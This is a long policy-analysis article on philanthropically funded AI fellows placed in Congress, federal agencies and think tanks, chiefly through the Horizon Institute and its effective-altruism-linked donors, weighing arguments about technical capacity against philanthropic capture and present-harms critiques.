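# Privately Funded AI Experts in Government: Technical Capacity or Philanthropic Capture?

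## How privately funded AI experts come to work in government

Charities, rather than the government, pay some of the experts who advise the US Congress and federal agencies on artificial intelligence (AI). In such placements, an outside body selects, trains or pays the expert, and the host government office or policy institution directs the work. The practice is much older than the current interest in AI. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. Some placements are publicly paid. The American Political Science Association's congressional fellowship has taken federal employees since the 1960s, with their home agencies sponsoring them for the year, according to the association's *Prospective Fellow Resources*.

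Funding sources have changed since 2022, and much of the money for AI placements now comes from safety philanthropy, which is charitable funding aimed mainly at reducing catastrophic risk (the risk that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or comparable harm). Supporters say the money fills a gap in government expertise. Critics say it lets a few donors with a narrow worldview influence regulation.

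### The donor and the intermediary

The largest AI safety philanthropy is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for the most effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017. When it changed its name, it said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

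Coefficient Giving also funds causes other than AI, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy lists global health, animal rights and the effective altruism community among them. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations between 2026 and 2028. Placing AI experts in government costs little by comparison.

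Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Many adherents came to see advanced AI as a threat to humanity's survival and began working to make it safe, some at frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). Moskovitz has publicly identified with the movement, which is a large part of why people argue about the placements.

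Donors usually deal with host offices through an intermediary, and the one at the centre of the dispute is the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, described how it began in an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). After a doctorate in political science and a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, he helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. While hiring there in 2019, he kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. They were risky to hire, and he had few programmes to send them to.

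Open Philanthropy agreed to try out a fellowship and to incubate it, since Zwetsloot had neither a registered charity nor experience running one. According to its grant record, Open Philanthropy awarded $2,869,940 in January 2022 for what it then called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. The money went directly to individual fellows and to some of their host organisations, and it also covered running costs. The first cohort therefore had no legally separate intermediary between it and the funder, though Zwetsloot says he ran the project independently even then. Horizon became a separate nonprofit after that first cycle, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy, and spent $2.66 million in its first independent year.

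The Horizon Institute has since found other donors, though it is hard to tell how many separate people are behind the money. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of US tax filings, lists $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million, about two fifths of the recorded total. Nearly half came from the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($6.5 million). Both manage donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that keep the original giver's name out of the recipient's public filings.

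The totals are rough. Grantable dates the $11.8 million grant to 2023, but Cause IQ, which also compiles tax filings, lists only $3.9 million in contributions to Horizon for that year. Horizon may have booked the grant as income in one year and received the cash in another.

### One placement, from application to next job

Horizon's call for the cohort that starts work in 2027, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), describes the whole process a fellow goes through.

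Applications to Horizon closed on 30 August 2026, and it planned to make most offers by the end of November. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. Horizon looks for knowledge of AI, biotechnology or another emerging technology and does not require policy experience. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology.

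From January to March 2027, the new fellows train part-time and mostly online while keeping their current jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in policy. Matching takes place in April and May. Fellows decide which host offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. The host offices decide whether to make an offer, and most fellows get more than one. On this account, neither the donor nor Horizon assigns fellows to offices, but Horizon chooses who enters the pool, what they learn before they arrive and which introductions to make. Any influence at this stage would have to come through those choices.

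Horizon starts paying once the placement begins, usually in summer. For 2027 it offers three levels:

| Level | Typical experience | Base salary | First term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD; think tanks only | $78,000 | 6 months |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more, with leadership experience | $190,000 or more | 12 months |

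Every fellow also gets $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 to move to Washington. A second term is possible. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, so the middle rate has risen by almost a quarter in four years. Zwetsloot said then that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. The senior level, new for 2027, conflicts somewhat with that principle, though experienced specialists could usually earn more in industry.

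According to Horizon's call, the fellow's work is "fully supervised and directed by their host organization." The donor has no formal role in it, and Horizon told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it turns away donors who want particular policy outcomes. Not all of the work concerns AI. One early fellow helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' programme of free home Covid tests.

Fellowships often lead to careers in policy. Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government, which includes think tanks as well as public office. The Washington Examiner describes a data scientist who spent his fellowship at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers controls on chip exports. He studied whether export controls could reduce risks where AI and biology meet, and afterwards received an offer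 to continue in government. Horizon exists to produce this result, which also means that donors can influence who works in government long after their funding ends.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in a recruitment advert that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, with another 35, its largest cohort so far, in training or placement during 2026. At the 2027 rates, 35 fellows on the middle salary would cost a little over $5 million a year in pay and stipends. That is a small sum by Washington standards, but few offices there have anyone who specialises in AI.

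### Two routes into government and a looser one beside them

In Congress, a fellow joins a member's personal office or the staff of a committee while an outside organisation pays the salary. House and Senate ethics rules permit this. The arrangement appeals to offices because they get a specialist without spending their own budget. In October, Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is...*, could find no House member who directly employed someone to work only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to recruit the first. Irwin reports that most technical knowledge in Congress comes from committee staff, whose briefings the members' own aides then adapt.

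The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow someone from a university, a state or local government or a qualifying nonprofit for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The agency and the lending organisation negotiate who pays, and the lender may cover the whole cost. While on assignment, the borrowed person must obey the main federal conflict-of-interest laws. The Act's definition of a federal agency covers the executive branch and certain legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, but does not name congressional members' offices or committees. House and Senate rules govern fellowships there, although press accounts of the dispute, including the Washington Examiner's, describe the Act as the basis for them.

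The third route is through think tanks, where the government has no say in who pays a researcher. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment written for potential donors, lists Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Center for Strategic and International Studies among the think tanks that host Horizon fellows. Fellows at think tanks have no official powers, but they may write the analysis that officials read. A fellow can also spend the first year at a think tank and the second in government.

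Donors can also fund think tanks instead of fellowships. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found that several well-funded AI policy groups had appeared within months, most of them with links to EA. GovAI (2026), a research group that dates from 2016, announced in November that it had opened a permanent Washington office and started two programmes to train people for US AI policy. It also hoped to expand its US policy team from five people to dozens.

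### Other programmes

TechCongress, which gets less attention than Horizon, places technologists with members and committees of both parties. Its *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists 14 people in Congress, working on subjects from export controls and AI to consumer privacy and the electricity grid. It also lists six AI Security fellows in the executive branch, most of them at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests frontier models for national security risks. Two hold more senior roles than the junior, memo-drafting jobs usually associated with fellows. One leads the centre's Agent Security team, and the other leads its industry partnerships and standards work.

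AAAS runs the oldest of the scientific fellowships, which covers every field of science. Technology companies helped pay for one of its AI cohorts. Fellows at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, develop their own proposals for government, whereas Horizon fellows work on whatever their host office needs. In *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026), the Federation reported 3,700 applicants for its latest AI safety fellowship, which covers topics such as how government should evaluate frontier models and how to strengthen protections against biological threats. The Federation's model is more openly political than Horizon's, since it wants its fellows to arrive at policy positions, while Horizon says it takes none.

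### The Politico report of October 2023

The public dispute began on 13 October 2023, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised his findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, then majority leader Chuck Schumer's chief lieutenants on AI legislation, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Judiciary Committee member who was working on plans to license AI, and his fellow had come to Congress straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland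 Security, and on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

The report had much of its force because Congress had just begun to consider how to regulate AI, and staff paid from outside government were working in the offices most likely to write the rules. Their funder, Open Philanthropy, had also committed $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, one of the companies those rules would bind. Critics told Politico that the network pushed Washington towards a focus on long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain technology firms sooner.

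Lazzaro calls the influence covert, which is too strong for at least the first cohort, since Open Philanthropy's grant page names those fellows and their hosts. A list of placements also does not show what the fellows did. Bordelon established where the fellows worked and who paid them, and both sides have argued from those facts since.

Horizon, its funders and charities such as Founders Pledge defend placements as a way to bring scarce knowledge into government. Researchers in AI ethics object that focusing on catastrophic risk draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and labour abuses. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, sees a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies in which their funders have a stake. Parts of the AI industry and the Trump administration object instead that EA wants too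 much regulation. By September 2026, Forlini reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was attacking the movement by name and Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, had called its ideology "dangerous."

Horizon has ties to both parties. The Washington Examiner counted nine of its fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, who became President Trump's science adviser in 2025, as a member of Horizon's board.

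Britain has a similar argument. A month before Bordelon's article, Politico's Laurie Clarke reported that Silicon Valley figures who feared an AI catastrophe were shaping Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI plans.

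## The case for placements: government cannot judge AI without outside experts

Supporters of placements seldom set out their whole case in one place. Put together from what Horizon, its backers and sympathetic policy researchers have said, it runs like this:

1. Lawmakers and officials have to settle technical questions about AI.
2. Government employs too few people who can answer them.
3. Public pay and public hiring will not close the gap soon.
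4. Where government lacks independent experts, AI companies supply the answers.
5. Experts paid from outside therefore improve government's decisions.

Government has too few AI experts. The usual explanation, low pay, is weaker than it seems. The conclusion that government cannot judge AI without outside experts has less direct evidence than any of the premises.

### What lawmakers have to decide

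Horizon and TechCongress place their fellows in Washington, where Congress had dozens of AI bills across both chambers in September, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Some are very long. The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, runs to nearly 270 pages. State legislatures have introduced many more bills, 1,346 across 48 states in 2026, according to *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

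Many of these bills depend on technical facts. Irwin reports that the Kill Switch Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran co-sponsored in July, would order leading AI firms to keep the ability to shut down or throttle their models. Someone on the staff has to ask what that could mean for a model whose developer has already let the public download it.

### One question, worked through

Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets this threshold at 10²⁶ operations (individual additions or multiplications). A senator who wants a similar threshold in a federal bill might ask an aide which models it would cover and when it would become outdated.

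A common rule of thumb helps with coverage. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Two of the six go on making a prediction and four on working out how to correct it. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text, the sum is:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵

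That falls below the line, but the sum covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns from raw text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) describes the next stage, reinforcement learning, as the one that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. If reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pretraining, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. California's law counts both stages, but a bill that mentioned only pretraining would not cover this model.

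Many models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so an aide who puts the total parameter count into the formula could get an answer ten times too high. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, so the bill's drafters have to specify whether the large model's computation counts.

The threshold also goes out of date. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations when the law passed would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after that. A developer could then match the original model's ability while staying well under the threshold. And as computing gets cheaper, models that raise no concerns may cross it.

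The aide might look for a better measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Such limits would slow down both men's companies, so an aide who wants a second opinion needs someone who understands the argument and works for neither company.

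None of this requires a leading researcher. Someone with a good grounding in machine learning could explain it in an afternoon, and a chatbot could explain much of it in a minute, though one of the same companies would probably have made the chatbot. A leading researcher would also have no special authority over where to draw the line, because that depends on how much risk the public will accept and how much burden it will put on developers.

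### How few specialists there are

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 2% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into government in 2024, up from a low of 0.7% in 2021. The figure Founders Pledge gives donors, less than 1%, is therefore out of date. The chart behind the report's percentages implies that nine graduates went into government in 2024 and two in 2021. Industry took 288 in 2024 and academia 145. The number going into government has not exceeded nine in any year since 2010, so the near tripling of the share has made little practical difference.

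PhDs are a poor measure of what a congressional office needs, and Horizon does not require them. Congressional staffing is better evidence of a shortage of expertise. Irwin reports that House members' own offices appear to have no aides who work only on AI, and that the majority party hires most of the committee staff they rely on. The minority therefore has fewer experts, and members who sit on none of the relevant committees have less access to experts. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that the shortage is worst on the right. He said aides come to him saying their boss wants to do something on AI, and "that's all the direction I've gotten." Hammond has a stake in this, since his think tank trains congressional staff in AI policy and has hosted Horizon fellows.

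Congress does have some experts of its own. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits and advises on its behalf, set up a science and technology team that has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, calls it "better than nothing." But the team has to cover all of science and technology, not just AI.

The executive branch has lost technical staff quickly. Between 20 January and 31 December 2025, 19,519 technology, data and telecommunications employees left the federal government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). New hires replaced few of them, leaving a net loss of 17,228. The government laid off only about 450 of those who left. The others retired, resigned or accepted an offer to leave, though many former employees say they did so under pressure.

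Many of those who left ran computer systems and would never have assessed an AI model, so the total overstates the loss of AI expertise. Cuts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) matter more here, because it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American Institute of Physics reports that NIST and the Department of Energy each lost roughly 15 to 17% of their staff, compared with about 10% for the whole civilian workforce. The heaviest losses at the science agencies were in administration and programme management.

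### Pay is only part of the problem

Supporters often begin with salaries. Transformer says Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia can offer pay and stock that Congress could not possibly match. That is surely right for the researchers those companies most want.

Horizon's experience suggests that pay is not what keeps its fellows from entering government. The standard salary for its 2026 cohort was $113,000 (Horizon Institute for Public Service, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*), and its co-founder Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that fellows' pay was nowhere near a private-sector salary. People still apply, and by Horizon's count over 90% of alumni stay in policy or government. Using a narrower measure, TechCongress reports that 30 of its 130 fellows had become full-time congressional staff (*From Fellows to Staffers*, 2025).

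The government can also attract applicants. Its new Tech Force, which aims to hire 1,000 early-career technologists, had drawn 6,000 applications by February, Nextgov/FCW reported. Max Stier of the Partnership for Public Service, which campaigns for better government, pointed out that some of the administration's new recruitment programmes duplicate teams it had closed. He also fears that loyalists rather than nonpartisan experts will fill the empty posts.

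Zwetsloot thinks the main obstacle to bringing AI experts into government is cultural. He says engineers and government hiring managers work in different cultures and do not find each other, and he repeats someone's comparison of Horizon to a dating app. Founders Pledge adds that government hiring is slow and hard to navigate. Supporters less often mention citizenship, which is a further obstacle. According to Stanford HAI, 55% of those who earned PhDs in AI software subjects at American universities in 2024 were not US residents, and most federal civil service jobs are open only to citizens.

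Congress could remove most of these obstacles, apart from citizenship, from its own offices. Kosar told Transformer that Congress can fund its support agencies at whatever level it likes, but few members will argue for more staff while voters think it has too many. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Kosar considers privately funded fellowships broadly positive, but asks why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself?"

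The claim that public hiring will not close the gap soon therefore holds, but only as a forecast about politics. Zwetsloot accepts much of this. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships are too small to meet the need and that government should have permanent in-house capacity. That makes placements a stopgap, but they can last longer than intended because an office that gets a specialist free has less reason to ask for the money to employ one.

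### The companies' experts

Supporters say that without independent advice, lawmakers will rely on the companies they are trying to regulate. Max Moran (2026) reports in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that six of the largest technology companies together employ more than 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. TechCongress had 15 fellows across the House and Senate in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. Transformer found that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI a combined $6 million. Meta and Google also lobby on many issues besides AI.

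Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which has many chip experts but also earns its money by selling chips, so its view of export rules is hard to separate from its revenue. A congressional office that wants to know whether a particular chip would help a foreign military may find that the best-informed people available work for the company that sells it.

These figures show that companies have a large presence, but not how often an office takes a company's word because it has nobody else to ask. Transformer says company briefings "fill the vacuum" but offers no measurement. Universities, watchdog groups and the Government Accountability Office also brief Congress. The argument supports placements only if the fellows are themselves independent of the companies, and some came straight from AI firms. Zwetsloot replies that former employees can be among a company's sharper critics because of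 what they saw there.

There is even less evidence that fellows improve decisions. Founders Pledge interviewed current and former fellows and other people in Washington policy, who praised Horizon's ability to find good placements. The fellows said Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence, and it did not compare the work of offices with and without fellows. Zwetsloot himself expects many of the benefits to be long-term and rather nebulous.

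Knowledge presumably makes some difference. An aide who can do the threshold calculation will draft a better definition than one who can't, but the evidence supports little more than that.

### Horizon's defence of its neutrality

Critics say the fellows' advice may carry their funders' worldview. Horizon's main reply, given to the Washington Examiner, is that the host organisation entirely drives a fellow's work. It also said that it does not "take or advance particular policy positions". Since offices choose among candidates and fellows choose among offers, neither Horizon nor a donor can count on placing a particular person in a particular office.

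This is a good answer to the suspicion that donors issue instructions, but a weaker answer to concerns about quieter influence. An office can direct technical work closely only if someone there understands it, and supporters say offices lack such people. The more serious the shortage, the more fellows use their own judgement to decide what the member hears, which risks to put first and which experts to call. Hammond's aides, with no direction beyond "something on AI", would have had wide discretion. Zwetsloot's description is also looser than Horizon's formal one. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the fellow and the host decide together what the fellow works on.

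Horizon also points to the variety of its placements, which suggests that the programme does not exist to help one party. Its congressional placements lean slightly Republican, nine to six, and its think tank hosts have included the conservative Heritage Foundation as well as RAND, a research organisation whose chief executive, Jason Matheny, has links to effective altruism.

But the critics object to a worldview, and worries about advanced AI do not divide neatly by party. While the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow, it drafted letters with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, about Nvidia's relationship with China. The letters may well have been the senators' own idea. Still, they show that a funder who cared about chip exports would have reason to want fellows in both parties' offices, so an even split of fellows between the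 parties cannot rule out that motive.

Horizon says its donors also span the ideological spectrum. Outsiders would struggle to check this because so much of the money comes through donor-advised funds.

The most direct reply to concerns about worldview is that fellows hold differing views. The Washington Examiner reports that some have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing burdensome regulation. A person close to Horizon told the paper that fellows' views on effective altruism and export controls vary widely, and that some fellows are sceptical. The article doesn't name the essays or their authors, and the person was describing impressions from socialising with fellows. If the essays are as described, Horizon does not demand agreement, but they don't show whether a tenth of the fellows dissent or half.

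### Who chooses the people offices choose from

Host offices can reject any candidate, but they choose from a group that Horizon has already selected. Suppose 70 of 100 trained fellows thought catastrophic risk was the most important issue in AI policy, and offices chose among them without regard to that view. About 70% of the placements would go to people who held it, even if no donor tried to influence the offices' choices.

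Horizon says it does not screen for ideology, and it may be right. A pool can lean one way without a screen, because people choose whether to apply and recruiters tend to see merit in the kinds of experience they know. Zwetsloot and Horizon's senior director for programmes both came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had the same main funder as Horizon's first cohort. An effective altruism opportunities board advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks." University careers services, including those at Binghamton and Rutgers, also advertise the fellowship, so the invitation reaches well beyond the movement. The advertisements do not show where the successful applicants heard about it.

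The Horizon Institute for Public Service says the training course that all fellows take includes AI and biosecurity policy debates. Zwetsloot says the course imparts no policy positions. Even a balanced course has to give some subjects more time than others. A fellow who spent three weeks on engineered pandemics and one afternoon on biased hiring software would probably arrive in government thinking the pandemics matter more.

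Horizon could answer much of this with records that only it has of who applied, who got in and what each group had written about AI beforehand. If the people it accepted were no more worried about catastrophe than the people it turned down, any lean among them would have to come from who applies rather than from Horizon's selection.

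## The case of AI ethics researchers: catastrophic risk pushed present harms aside

A lean towards catastrophic risk among Horizon's fellows would matter more if it harmed other causes, and AI ethics researchers say it does great harm to theirs. They study present harms, such as biased hiring software and automated surveillance, and many had published on them long before ChatGPT made AI a subject for Congress. Timnit Gebru, one of the best known, co-led Google's ethical AI team and co-wrote a paper on the harms of ever larger language models. Google then ousted her, according to Leach (2026) in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*.

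The critics make three claims, and each needs its own evidence. They say that staff drawn from one network share one view of which harms matter, that talk of future catastrophe suits companies that want to avoid rules now, and that catastrophic risk took up limited attention that present harms needed.

### A shared view among placed staff

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made the first claim in Bordelon's 2023 Politico article. "They're so organized, they're so homogenous in their ideology," she said of Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists it funds. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, compared the network to one that former Google executive Eric Schmidt had built, and described the method as "planting various people in various places with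 appropriate funding."

Bordelon found one document that supports their case. In August 2022, while Open Philanthropy was still incubating the fellowship, it wrote that the programme was open to people who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts," but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. By October 2023, the wording no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship, and Horizon denies screening for belief in long-term AI risks. The document is therefore weak evidence about whom Horizon picks now, though it is good evidence that the funder once saw an interest in catastrophic risk as a reason to consider someone.

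Some host offices described work that had little to do with catastrophic AI risk. Senator Todd Young's spokesperson said his fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had limited involvement in AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly subsidises chipmaking and research. These offices had reason to play down the fellows' influence, but their accounts are specific enough for a reporter to check.

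The critics have a smaller presence on Capitol Hill. In September 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen, the Algorithmic Justice League and other groups held a briefing there on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought this loose alliance was badly outmatched. A congressional fellow works in an office for a year and can answer questions as they come up, long after an afternoon briefing has ended.

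### Whose interests talk of catastrophe serves

In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, called the extinction warnings a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story." She said people were using it to hijack attention from the problem that regulation needs to solve. A rule requiring bias audits would cost a company that sells hiring software money this year, while a rule about machines that escape human control might cost it nothing for a decade. Damini Satija of Amnesty International said the agenda of the British government's AI summit that November "clearly favours the interests of the tech industry."

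Not all companies behaved as this claim predicts. At a Senate hearing in 2023, IBM's Christina Montgomery called for regulating specific uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself." Many ethics researchers also want rules on uses, though much stricter ones. That November, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate challenges, which is close to the critics' own complaint. That argument can also serve Meta's interests, because the company gives its models away for others to build on, and rules aimed at the most capable models would threaten that business.

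*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into premises and examines at each step whether talk of existential risk is the cause. Hype and investment may have risen along with that talk, but companies in most profitable markets hype their products. Even a company that points to future risks may have its own reasons for doing so.

Leach's study suggests that talk of AI's future benefits served companies better than talk of catastrophe. She analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, at which the technology industry supplied the largest group of witnesses. In her reading, talk of future benefits pushed present harms aside. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI might one day help with climate change and cancer, but added that current systems could not yet do so. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, later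 listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Several witnesses and senators also treated AI's spread as inevitable, which made limits on it seem pointless. The hearings show that safety philanthropy was not the only force competing for senators' attention. But Leach chose her passages to trace industry influence and did not count how often each theme appeared, so they cannot show that talk of benefits displaced present harms more than talk of catastrophe did.

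Raji's related objection, that licensing advanced AI would entrench the largest companies, is one she shares with parts of the industry.

### What the survey experiments measured

The claim about attention is the most important of the three and the easiest to assert without evidence. Venkatasubramanian told Bordelon that people who want rules on technology feel they get "one shot" before Congress loses interest. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention." *Nature*'s editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Big bang, low bar* quotes that line and replies to it.

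Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about catastrophic risk distract the public from AI's present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

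One group read five news headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they occurred.

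The headlines had some effect. On a five-point scale, those about existential risk raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the critics were right about the public, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The changes in those ratings were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
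|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck.

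Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to the one the critics' argument predicts, though only one of the six is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact, is in the predicted direction, but its p-value is about 0.001 above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Such a narrow miss doesn't justify dismissing the result. A better reason to doubt it is that the third study, which was larger, did not repeat it. That study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one looks unlikely. The two studies differed slightly in design, as participants in the third rated every statement and those in the second rated one of each type.

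Participants also thought from the start that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and similarly found that concern rises more when the subject affects people's own lives, such as lost jobs or mental health. If safety donors had hoped to turn the public away from present harms, they have had little success.

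Hoes drew a limited conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, goes further and treats the distraction claim as false. The experiments cannot support that, because Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, which they did not study.

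### From opinion to an office with limited time

On a rating scale, someone who becomes more worried about runaway AI can give it an eight out of ten and leave biased hiring software at nine. But a congressional office has to prioritize, because a member can sponsor and push only a few bills.

Suppose a senator has one technology aide, who can spend ten hours a week on AI. The aide is drafting a bill on hiring software and another on deepfakes, and the senator has time to champion two AI bills before the next election. A fellow who is interested in engineered pandemics then joins the office and spends 40 hours a week on AI. The office now spends 50 hours a week on AI, and the aide still spends ten of them on present harms. But after six months the fellow has a polished biosecurity bill and experts ready to testify. The senator chooses that bill and the deepfakes bill, and postpones the hiring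 bill.

A free fellow therefore adds to staff time, so any crowding out has to be over things donors can't buy more of, namely the member's own hours, places on a committee's calendar, or room in a larger bill. The opposite could also happen. A fellow who knows how to test AI models might improve the hiring bill, or persuade the senator to make time for a third. Congressional offices don't publish how their staff spend the day, so outsiders can rarely tell which happened.

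There is some evidence that catastrophic risks can strongly hold a senator's attention. After witnesses including Jeff Alstott of RAND testified about existential risks from AI in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul." Nobody has shown that Romney set aside other concerns as a result. RAND's spokesperson told Bordelon that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI.

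Blumenthal's office hosted a Horizon fellow, so his hearings are a small test of whether catastrophic risk pushed present harms aside. Of the six hearings Leach studied, one was about journalism and another was about election deepfakes. Catastrophic risk got plenty of time in the others, but it did not dominate the schedule.

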